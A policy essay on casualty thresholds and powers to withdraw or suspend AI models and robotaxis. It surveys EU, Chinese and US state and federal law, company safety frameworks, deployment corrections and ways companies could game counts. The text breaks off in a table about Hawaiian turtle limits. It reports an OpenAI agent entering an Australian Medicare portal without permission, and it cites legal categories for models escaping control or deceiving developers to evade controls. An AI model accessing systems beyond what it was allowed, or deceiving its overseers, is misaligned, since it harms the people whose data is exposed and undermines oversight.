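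The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It can use them without showing that anyone has been hurt. To demand safety measures, it needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

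National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, meaning the products that companies build with models. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's requirements, the authority can give the company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must restrict or ban the system. Authorities probably have little to enforce yet, since the main requirements for standalone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

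China comes closer to requiring authorisation. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers the main chatbots. Officials can order a company to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. The measures set no casualty threshold, and the reviews focus heavily on what a chatbot might write about politics and other sensitive subjects. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

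### The figure of 50 in state law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives its definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of three things:

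- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The figure has two main uses. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

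California's SB 53 gives the state no way to withdraw a frontier model, even one that helped a group make a nerve agent that killed 60 people. If the developer reports the attack on time, has made no misleading statements and has followed its own framework, it has complied with the law and can keep selling access to the model. If it fails to report the attack, it could be fined up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the penalty to apply. Victims could still sue under other laws, and the federal government might step in.

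New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use the same definition. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and the company must publish a summary of the findings. A bad audit doesn't stop a deployment. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

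| Law | Casualty figure | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (final) | More than 50 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025 version) | 100 or more | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | A court could order it |

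The last row shows how much New York changed its law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, so a judge could have ordered a company to take a model offline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed both the ban and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

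The casualty figure therefore fell from 100 to 51 while the consequence became much milder. California's proposals changed in a similar way. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its successor, SB 53, initially had neither rule. A draft of SB 53 that the committee analysed that following year still put the casualty figure at more than 100 people.

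The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants federal law to ban unreasonably risky releases. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that such a ban would give the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. That argument is right but incomplete. Under SB 53, a company can comply by describing weak safeguards honestly, but neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act specified how likely a disaster had to be. A one in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths have the same expected toll, and a company couldn't tell from either bill whether a court would consider both unreasonable. Aircraft engineers can at least compare their forecasts with the FAA's guideline values.

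### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous model. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two representatives and four colleagues introduced the Act as a separate bill in July, and the House referred it to committee on the 23rd, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it.

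Section 8 of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill borrows California's figures of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the risk has to be present or impending. An order can cover sales to the public, further development or the company's own internal use. It works like this:

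1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
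3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding that explains the facts and the reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.

A suspension could therefore last at most 135 days without a renewal. The Secretary would have to lift it earlier if the company met the conditions in the order or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company that disputed the order might have to wait more than a month for a judge to hear its case.

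This is the closest the figure of 50 comes to ending a deployment, but it's still a forecast. The Secretary could suspend a model that had never hurt anyone, but would have no ground for suspending one that had already contributed to 60 deaths if its developer had reliably fixed the fault. The power resembles the one a US health secretary used against phenformin in 1977, which also depended on the harm that waiting would cause.

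The bill defines scope more carefully than most of the rules for cars and drugs. Unless it specifies otherwise, a suspension order also covers modified versions of the model, including compressed versions and mergers with other models. It also covers models that anyone bound by the order later trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A company couldn't avoid the order by making a few changes and renaming the model. The Secretary can also limit the suspension to certain uses or users, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards.

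The one kind of revocation that the bill makes mandatory applies to auditors. The largest developers would need assessments from independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Officials would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out. Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, much as drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms.

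Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would create an approval that the government could withdraw, which a casualty threshold needs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

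In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### What AI companies have promised

Because there is no regulatory approval to revoke, a model's developer usually decides whether to withdraw it. The largest developers have safety policies that set triggers for action, but most of these triggers are capabilities that the company finds in tests. If a model is good enough at helping a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, the company has to add stronger safeguards before releasing it. This lets the company act before anyone is hurt, which matters most for the rarest and largest disasters.

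Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 contained an unusually clear promise about models already in use. If the company found that a released model needed stronger safeguards, it would first try temporary measures. If those weren't enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and offer a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its broader pledge not to release models without adequate protection already in place, which shows how easily a company can weaken a voluntary rule.

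OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses this threshold to decide which dangers to test for. A model that it rates as highly capable in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. The threshold is far above California's figure of 50, but SB 53 also requires large developers to have a framework for harms between the two.

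Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give significant help with serious cyberattacks. Here too, the main decision comes before a general release, when the company reviews the safety case for any model that has reached one of these levels.

SB 53 gives these promises some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a framework promised to withdraw a model after a certain number of deaths, the company would have a legal duty to do so. If it refused, it would risk a fine of at most $1 million per violation. It could also change the promise without anyone's permission, though it would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with SB 53, so promises that appear only in its voluntary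 policy may not be enforceable.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

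This incident would count as zero under a casualty threshold, but it was still serious. Even a small data breach can be a near miss, because an agent that gets into one government system without permission may be able to get into others, including systems that control medical equipment or electricity.

California's incident reports might also have missed it. SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident:

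| Kind of incident | Would the Medicare breach count? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury | No, the agent entered someone else's system |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if the agent deceived OpenAI in this way |

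The FRONTIER Act's July text has a broader definition that includes any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the breach could have qualified. The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the incident gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. New York dropped that wording from its final law and adopted California's requirement of death or injury.

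Even with a report, an official might not have wanted to take the whole model offline over a minor breach. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users, and almost none of them were using an agent to enter government portals. It would have made more sense to limit what the agents could do until OpenAI understood the failure.

### From user limits to shutdown

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, introduced a framework for such partial responses. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, because tests before release can't find every danger. Users may discover new ways to extend a model's abilities, and a model may behave differently once it interacts with other software. Their five kinds of correction can be combined:

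| Correction | Example for an agent that breaks into websites |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block the accounts whose agents did it |
| Frequency limits | Let each agent make fewer requests an hour |
| Capability restrictions | Remove the agent's access to the open web |
| Use restrictions | Prohibit agents from working on government or hospital systems |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, or even destroy it |

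These invented examples show why the right correction depends on the cause. Blocking accounts helps if users told their agents to break in, but does little if the agents broke in while carrying out an ordinary task. Removing web access would stop both kinds of break-in, but the agent could no longer book a train.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their framework with a fictional company that raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. This makes autonomous agents much more useful, and startups begin selling them. Journalists then discover that a political group used agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that other agents stole trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it identifies the attackers. The story involves no deaths, so a casualty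 threshold would have left the higher limit in place.

The framework has four stages. A company prepares by identifying threats, setting triggers and deciding who has the authority to act. It then monitors the model, carries out a correction when necessary, and repairs the model and restores the service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies set specific thresholds for responding, and that a dedicated team watch for problems, as security teams at large companies already do around the clock.

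Which corrections should be automatic remains an open question. Automation has the advantage of speed, since a faulty agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before a manager has read the first report. But monitoring systems also produce false alarms, and skilled attackers may learn to avoid them. A sensible rule would take into account how much harm a false alarm could do. Wrongly cutting off one agent's web access for two hours would annoy a few customers, while wrongly shutting down a model that hospitals use could harm patients.

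That suggests automatic limits for small corrections and human decisions for large ones. But companies have the strongest reasons to delay the large ones. Pulling a model can cost a company revenue, expose it to lawsuits and damage its reputation, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that cautious companies may lose ground to competitors that leave similar models running. An outside authority could make the decision instead, as under the FRONTIER Act. A casualty threshold could also act as a last resort in case both the company and the authority hesitated, but it would be worth having only if someone could carry out the withdrawal.

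### Hosted models

A model is easiest to withdraw when it runs only on its developer's servers, because users never receive a copy and the developer can cut off access. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began restoring the previous version within days because of complaints about the model's behaviour, without waiting for evidence that the flattery had hurt anyone.

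A government can also force a hosted service out of one country. Italy's data protection authority did this in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it with changes to its privacy information and age checks. The authority used privacy law, so it could act even though ChatGPT had never needed approval. Some people used VPNs to get around the block.

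Even a simple withdrawal can harm people who rely on the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying users within days. Some had come to depend on it emotionally. If a chatbot lost its authorisation because of suicides among its users, other users might lose something they relied on at a difficult moment. A regulator could require the company to keep a safer version running and direct people to human help.

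### Models inside other companies' products

Many people use a frontier model without knowing it, because another company has built it into a product. Suppose a software company sells hundreds of hospitals a tool that turns doctors' conversations into medical notes by sending every recording to a frontier model. If the model's developer withdraws it, the tool stops working in all of those hospitals at once.

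The software company may be able to switch to another model the same day, but it has tested its instructions and safety checks, and measured error rates, only with the old one. A hasty withdrawal could therefore replace a known risk with an unknown one. For example, the new model might leave out a drug allergy that the old one would have recorded. Testing it properly could take weeks, and in some countries a medical product might need a new regulatory assessment after the switch.

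O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare for this by writing deployment corrections into their contracts, so that customers know a model may be restricted or withdrawn. Developers should also agree on fallback systems with customers whose work affects safety. For example, a customer could keep a second model tested and ready, or make sure enough staff can write notes by hand for a week.

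The developer may not control every copy either. Some models run on cloud companies' servers, and a government or bank may have a copy on its own closed network. If the customer holds the parameters, the developer can revoke permission to use them but may have no technical way to turn the model off. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep control over access and to choose carefully which partners receive the parameters. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them on the suspended use, which would probably cover a cloud company that sells access to the model.

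### Open-weight models

Developers can't take back copies of an open-weight model once they publish it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 as an app and as a free download. Later that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's parameters and run them on their own hardware, or use a copy hosted by another company.

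Governments could still slow the spread of a dangerous open-weight model by ordering download sites to remove it and prohibiting cloud companies from offering it. Large businesses would mostly comply, and many casual users wouldn't bother looking for another copy. But someone planning a cyberattack would be among the least likely to delete their copy. The withdrawal would therefore reduce accidents among law-abiding users much more than it reduced deliberate misuse.

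The FRONTIER Act's rule on modified models has the same limit. It would stop the original developer from publishing a slightly altered version. It probably wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the parameters before the order, since that person wouldn't be acting with the developer.

For an open-weight model, a government can fully enforce only its decision on whether to allow publication. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by treating the release of a model's parameters as a substantial modification that requires a risk assessment, even if the company has already offered the model through its own servers. A developer could also begin with hosted access and publish the parameters only after enough people had used the model without serious harm. A casualty threshold could work until then, while the developer still had the only copy.

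## What happens after the threshold is crossed

Suppose a city's permit for a robotaxi fleet ends once the cars have caused five deaths. After four deaths, one of the cars hits a pedestrian, who dies two days later. The company and the police know about the death within hours, but the permit stays in force until someone certifies that it was the fifth.

The company shouldn't certify that the threshold has been crossed, because it benefits from a lower count. The department that approved the fleet may also be reluctant, since a crossing suggests it made a mistake. A coroner or crash investigator with no role in licensing would be a better choice, but would need a deadline. Without one, an official who wanted to keep the cars running could leave the file open. China's exit clause names no such official and sets no deadline. A city could prevent such delays by counting a death provisionally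 after, say, three days unless the certifier has found a reason to exclude it.

An order to stop "at once" should let each robotaxi finish its trip and drive to a depot, because cars that braked where they were would block the streets. Companies can send such instructions quickly. Since July 2026, the California DMV has required them to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official. If the cars are privately owned, the manufacturer must also tell the owners about a suspension and the reason for it.

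Most robotaxi passengers can switch to a taxi, a bus or their own car, though blind passengers may find the alternatives much worse. Potter reports that after California's freeway ban, Waymo's passengers could still take slower rides on ordinary streets. A hospital that loses an AI system would need more time to switch to an alternative, as phenformin patients did.

### Deciding before or after the deaths

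The main argument for making revocation automatic is that it protects the decision from pressure. Once the fifth death is confirmed, the company loses money every day its cars are parked. It can lobby the mayor, warn about jobs and commission a report that blames the pedestrian. The people who would die in the next crash can't lobby back, because they don't know they would be the victims. A city that fixes the consequence in advance decides before it knows which company it will affect. Economists call this precommitment. It works only if the rule is hard to change, so it offers little protection if the council can quickly amend the permit.

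The argument for judgement is that the city will know things on Monday that it didn't know when it wrote the rule. Someone may have pushed the pedestrian into the road. All four earlier deaths may have involved a sensor that the company has since replaced. Or the city's bus drivers may be on strike, and most passengers would have to drive.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this kind of choice as a question of when a law gets its content. A rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, has its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on unreasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when an official or judge applies it to a case. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but standards cost more to apply, both for courts and for people who want to know what they are allowed to do. Rules are therefore most useful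 for situations that come up often.

By that reasoning, revocation is poorly suited to a fixed rule. Few fleets will ever cross a threshold, and each crossing may involve a different system and a different kind of crash. Traffic violations suit fixed rules much better because they are frequent and similar.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as a law intends if they can easily find out how it applies to them. This argument supports casualty thresholds less than it supports speed limits. A driver can obey a speed limit by checking the speedometer, but a company can't simply choose to have four deaths instead of five. Knowing that a fifth death would end its approval doesn't help the company work out which fault to fix.

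Neither point addresses the worry about lobbying. Kaplow's analysis is mainly about the cost of information, while the case for precommitment comes from distrust of whoever decides later. A legislature has good reason to prefer a standard if it trusts its regulator, and may reasonably accept a cruder rule if it doesn't. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as separate from when its content is decided, so a rule set in advance can also be less crude. For example, the city could exclude deaths in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi, though every exception gives the company something else to dispute.

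### Notice and hearings

US federal agencies can't always revoke a licence automatically. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions, normally requires an agency to give a company written notice of the facts and a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements" before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke its licence. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has almost the same provision for licences to handle radioactive material.

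The required chance to comply is hard to apply to a casualty threshold, because a company can't reverse deaths. A company whose insurance has lapsed can buy a new policy, but a company with five deaths can only show that the count is wrong. An agency could reduce this problem by sending a formal warning after the third death, while the company still had time to fix its cars. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the warning as that chance.

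The agency could also rely on the safety exception. A judge might then ask why safety required immediate action in this case, and "the count reached five" is a weak answer on its own. The agency would have a stronger answer if it had explained, when adopting the rule, why a fleet with five deaths over a given mileage is probably dangerous.

Congress could instead write the threshold into a statute and expressly override section 558(c). It has made loss of a licence automatic before, in a law under which a US broadcaster's licence expires if the station stays off the air for 12 consecutive months. Congress later added an exception based on judgement to this very simple rule by allowing the Federal Communications Commission to reinstate such licences for reasons of fairness.

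Immediate suspension followed by a prompt hearing could satisfy both sides. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer's licence for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The state's rules presumed that the trainer was responsible unless he could show otherwise. The US Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the drug test gave it good reason to act, but ruled in his favour because state law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. A certified fifth death could likewise justify suspending an AI system's approval before a hearing.

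The UK Parliament chose a similar procedure for urgent cases involving automated vehicles. The minister can suspend an authorisation immediately, but has to give reasons in the notice, consider the company's reply as soon as reasonably practicable, and decide whether to lift the suspension. The minister can't normally use this procedure to withdraw an authorisation permanently. The company can appeal to a tribunal on the grounds that the facts were wrong, the decision was unreasonable or the minister made a procedural error. With an automatic threshold, an appeal would mostly concern the facts, because nobody would have made a decision that could be challenged as unreasonable.

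California's hearings are less independent, because the DMV's director or one of its employees conducts them. The company has to show why an immediate suspension should not continue. The department can reduce an immediate revocation to a suspension after a hearing.

Only the company can use either procedure. Families who thought officials had wrongly excluded a relative's death would have no right to a hearing under either one, nor would passengers who wanted the service back.

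### The cost of withdrawal

Withdrawing a system can increase deaths if people replace it with something more dangerous. At the death rates used earlier, withdrawing the safer fleet for a year in which it would have driven 100 million miles leads to 0.6 more deaths (1.2 − 0.6), while withdrawing the more dangerous fleet prevents 1.2 deaths.

This assumes that human drivers replace every mile, which is unlikely. In general,

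Extra deaths per year = M × (s × h − a)

where *M* is the fleet's yearly mileage in hundreds of millions, *s* is the share of those miles that people drive instead, *h* is the human death rate and *a* is the fleet's. If *s* is one half, withdrawing the safer fleet costs no lives at all: 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.6 = 0. The share could be well below one, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home, and nobody needs to replace the miles that robotaxis drive empty.

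If human drivers replaced all of Waymo's miles, a wrongful suspension of its whole service would cause three or four more crashes involving serious injury or death each month. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month and has roughly 0.2 fewer such crashes per million miles than human drivers.

The best-known estimate of what it costs to keep automated cars off the road comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. Their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares a policy of allowing automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

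| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. An early launch saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

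The result relies heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when more people use them. Waymo's record is some evidence against it, because the company achieved its low crash rates with a few thousand cars, without selling any to the public. Kalra also warned that a backlash against an early crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. Her husband was co-founder and president of the self-driving company Nuro at the time, though RAND says he had no influence on the report.

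Others reject the wider argument that delay kills people. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, complain that promoters of automated cars neglect other ways to reduce road deaths, and Zipper (2026) questions the idea that rules which slow the technology cause deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an argument that a drop in total deaths might still be unacceptable if more cyclists died. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treats a net reduction in harm as only the starting point for discussing acceptable safety.

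Kalra and Groves studied when to launch self-driving cars, not when to withdraw them. Their argument also applies well to permanently revoking approval for a system that is safer than human drivers, which could forfeit decades of benefit. It is much weaker against a suspension of a few weeks, especially if the company can keep testing and improving its cars during that time.

### Four designs

After the threshold is crossed, the regulator has to act without knowing whether the fleet is dangerous. At these rates, leaving a dangerous fleet on the road causes twice as many avoidable deaths per mile as withdrawing a safe one, so withdrawal saves lives on average if the chance that the fleet is dangerous is above one in three.

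Wald's test, with the limits calculated earlier, meets this condition. Suppose one in ten approved fleets is dangerous, so the odds before any driving are 1 to 9. When the test's ratio reaches 16, the odds become 16 to 9, or a 64% chance that the fleet is dangerous. That justifies stopping the cars, but the remaining 36% chance that the fleet is twice as safe as human drivers is a good reason not to make the withdrawal permanent straight away.

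| Design | What happens at the crossing | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic revocation | The authorisation ends | The company applies again from the beginning | A false alarm can last for years |
| Automatic suspension with review | The system stops temporarily | Officials decide whether to restore or revoke the authorisation | Officials can give in to pressure at the review |
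| Presumption against the operator | Officials must revoke by a set date unless the company proves its case | The company presents its evidence | The company holds most of the evidence |
| Graded limits | The fleet shrinks, or loses certain roads or hours | Limits tighten or relax as evidence arrives | Part of a dangerous system keeps running |

A regulator can combine these designs. China's pilot, for instance, has a suspension tier below its exit clause.

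The burden of proof can decide the case. Suppose a fleet has five deaths over 270 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would average 3.24. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have at least five deaths 23% of the time and at most five 89% of the time. From the death count alone, the regulator can't show with much confidence that the fleet is worse than human drivers, and the company can't show that it is better, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose. Putting the burden on the company makes sense, because it has the crash recordings and can look for other evidence.

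A graded limit works best if officials know which driving is most dangerous. Halving a fleet halves the deaths it causes, but also halves its benefits. For example, a fleet might drive 20 million miles a year at night, with six deaths per 100 million miles because of a camera fault, and 80 million miles by day, with 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles day or night, would drive every mile the fleet no longer did.

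- If nothing changes, 1.68 people die each year.
- If the whole fleet stops, 1.2 die.
- If only the night service stops, 0.72 die.

The narrow limit saves the most lives, but officials may need weeks to discover that darkness was the problem. They could avoid guessing by imposing a broad suspension for the first few weeks, then narrowing it once investigators have found the cause.

### Evidence for a return

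After repairing the system, the company can't assume that the old version's record applies to the new one, whether that means the deaths that crossed the threshold or the miles the fleet drove safely. It needs to test the repair directly, starting by reproducing the failure with the old software, because a test that the old version also passes can't show that the repair worked.

Suppose the old version drove into one in 200 closed work zones. If the repair had changed nothing, the cars would have a 5% chance of getting through 600 closures without entering one. A company could stage 600 closures in a few weeks. Staged closures may be easier than real ones, though, so the company should vary the lighting, the layout and the workers' behaviour. Waymo's repair for this fault failed on real freeways within months.

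General test mileage is much less informative. A company seeking a new California permit for light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV. Human drivers in Waymo's areas would average about 0.01 serious or fatal crashes over 50,000 miles. That distance can reveal common faults, but it can't show that a repaired system rarely kills people.

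Repairing the software may not be enough to regain approval. When the California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's driverless testing, it required the company to correct the deficiencies behind the suspension, including its failure to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. No software update could fix that failure, and officials who doubt a company's honesty may also doubt its test results. Independent tests or direct access to the data would help with both problems.

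The absence of deaths after a relaunch is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the repair failed and the fleet still has 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and a 50% chance that it worked and the rate is now 0.6. Over the next 10 million miles, the chance of seeing no deaths is 94% if the repair worked and 79% if it failed. Driving those miles without a death would therefore lower the probability that the repair failed only from 50% to about 45%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 164 million miles without a death. That would take 16 years if the fleet drove 100 million miles a year before the suspension and came back at a tenth of its size.

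Regulators can instead watch for injuries, near misses and repeats of the original failure while the fleet grows in stages. When regulators allowed the 737 MAX and the drug natalizumab to return, they also set conditions, such as pilot training and regular patient checks.

The rule must also specify what happens to the old count. If it stays at five, one more death stops the fleet again. If it goes back to zero, a company whose repair failed gets another full allowance. With the continuous version of Wald's test, the regulator could restart the ratio at 4 rather than 1. Two deaths in the first 77 million miles would then stop the fleet again, instead of the usual three. If those miles passed without a death, the ratio would fall to 1 and the company would be back under the ordinary rule.

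## How companies and others could game a fixed number

Suppose a robotaxi company loses its permit if its cars cause five deaths in a calendar year. The permit is worth $100 million to the company. It is now November, and the company expects its cars to cause another 0.5 deaths on average before the count restarts in January. By hiding a death, it gains

V × (R₁ − R₀)

where V is the value of the permit, R₁ is the chance of losing it if the company reports the death, and R₀ is the chance if it doesn't. The Poisson formula gives these figures:

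| Death the company could hide | Chance of revocation if reported | Chance if hidden | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 0.02% | $0.2 million |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2% | $1.3 million |
| Third | 9% | 1.4% | $7.6 million |
| Fourth | 39% | 9% | $30 million |
| Fifth | 100% | 39% | $61 million |

A company gains almost 400 times as much by hiding the fifth death as by hiding the first, so promptly reporting the first three is little evidence that it will report the fifth.

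The value of hiding a death also depends on when it happens. If the fifth death came early in the year, when the company still expected three more, hiding it would be worth only $5 million, because later deaths would probably end the permit anyway.

### Ways to stay under the limit

The simplest way to game the number is to leave a death unreported. A chatbot company can do this much more easily than a robotaxi company, and without lying. It can stop searching the news for deaths among its users, or delete conversations after 30 days.

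A company can also report a casualty but dispute how to classify it. It might argue that a pedestrian died of a heart attack just before the impact, or that a broken wrist isn't a serious injury. If it pays the family to settle in secret, the official who decides the case may never see the family's evidence.

A company could also avoid the count by having its cars hand control to a human just before impact. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers this by counting crashes in which the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. But a company could design its cars to hand over control earlier, or to call a remote operator whenever the road looks difficult. If the threshold counted only crashes during automated driving, a crash under the remote operator's control wouldn't count.

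Splitting a company can be even more effective. A fleet that averages eight deaths a year has a 90% chance of reaching a limit of five. If the owner divides it equally among four companies, each averages two deaths a year and has only a 5% chance of reaching the limit, though the streets are just as dangerous. Renaming the software has a similar effect if each version has its own count.

Companies can also avoid uses that are risky but valuable. A robotaxi company might stop picking people up outside bars at 2 a.m., and some of those people would then drive home drunk. A chatbot company might end every conversation that mentions suicide, including ones where the chatbot would have persuaded someone to call a friend. The regulator wants companies to avoid uses that their systems handle badly, but more people die if the alternative is more dangerous than the system.

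Outsiders can also push the count up. A rival would benefit most from an extra death when the company is one death short of the threshold. Few rivals would kill someone to get a competitor's approval revoked, but a rule that counted minor injuries, airbag deployments or stalled cars would be much easier to abuse. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. If a city suspended any fleet after 20 stalls, a few protesters could get one suspended in a single night. A rule can exclude deliberate interference, but then the company has a reason to blame its own failures on sabotage.

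Officials may also want to keep the count down, so they may demand stronger evidence for the fifth death than for the first four.

### Hawaii's turtle limits

The Hawaiian swordfish fishery is a good test of a fixed limit because its boats can hardly hide a turtle from the government observers on board. A court case over sea turtles led to the fishery's closure from 2001 to 2004. When it reopened, boats had to use large circle hooks and fish bait instead of narrower hooks and squid, as Swimmer and Gutierrez (2015), in *Analysis of United States Longline Fishing Regulations and Effects on Sea Turtles*, describe. The fleet also had annual limits on interactions with two species:

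| Period | Loggerhead limit | Leatherback limit | Closures |
|---|---|---|---|
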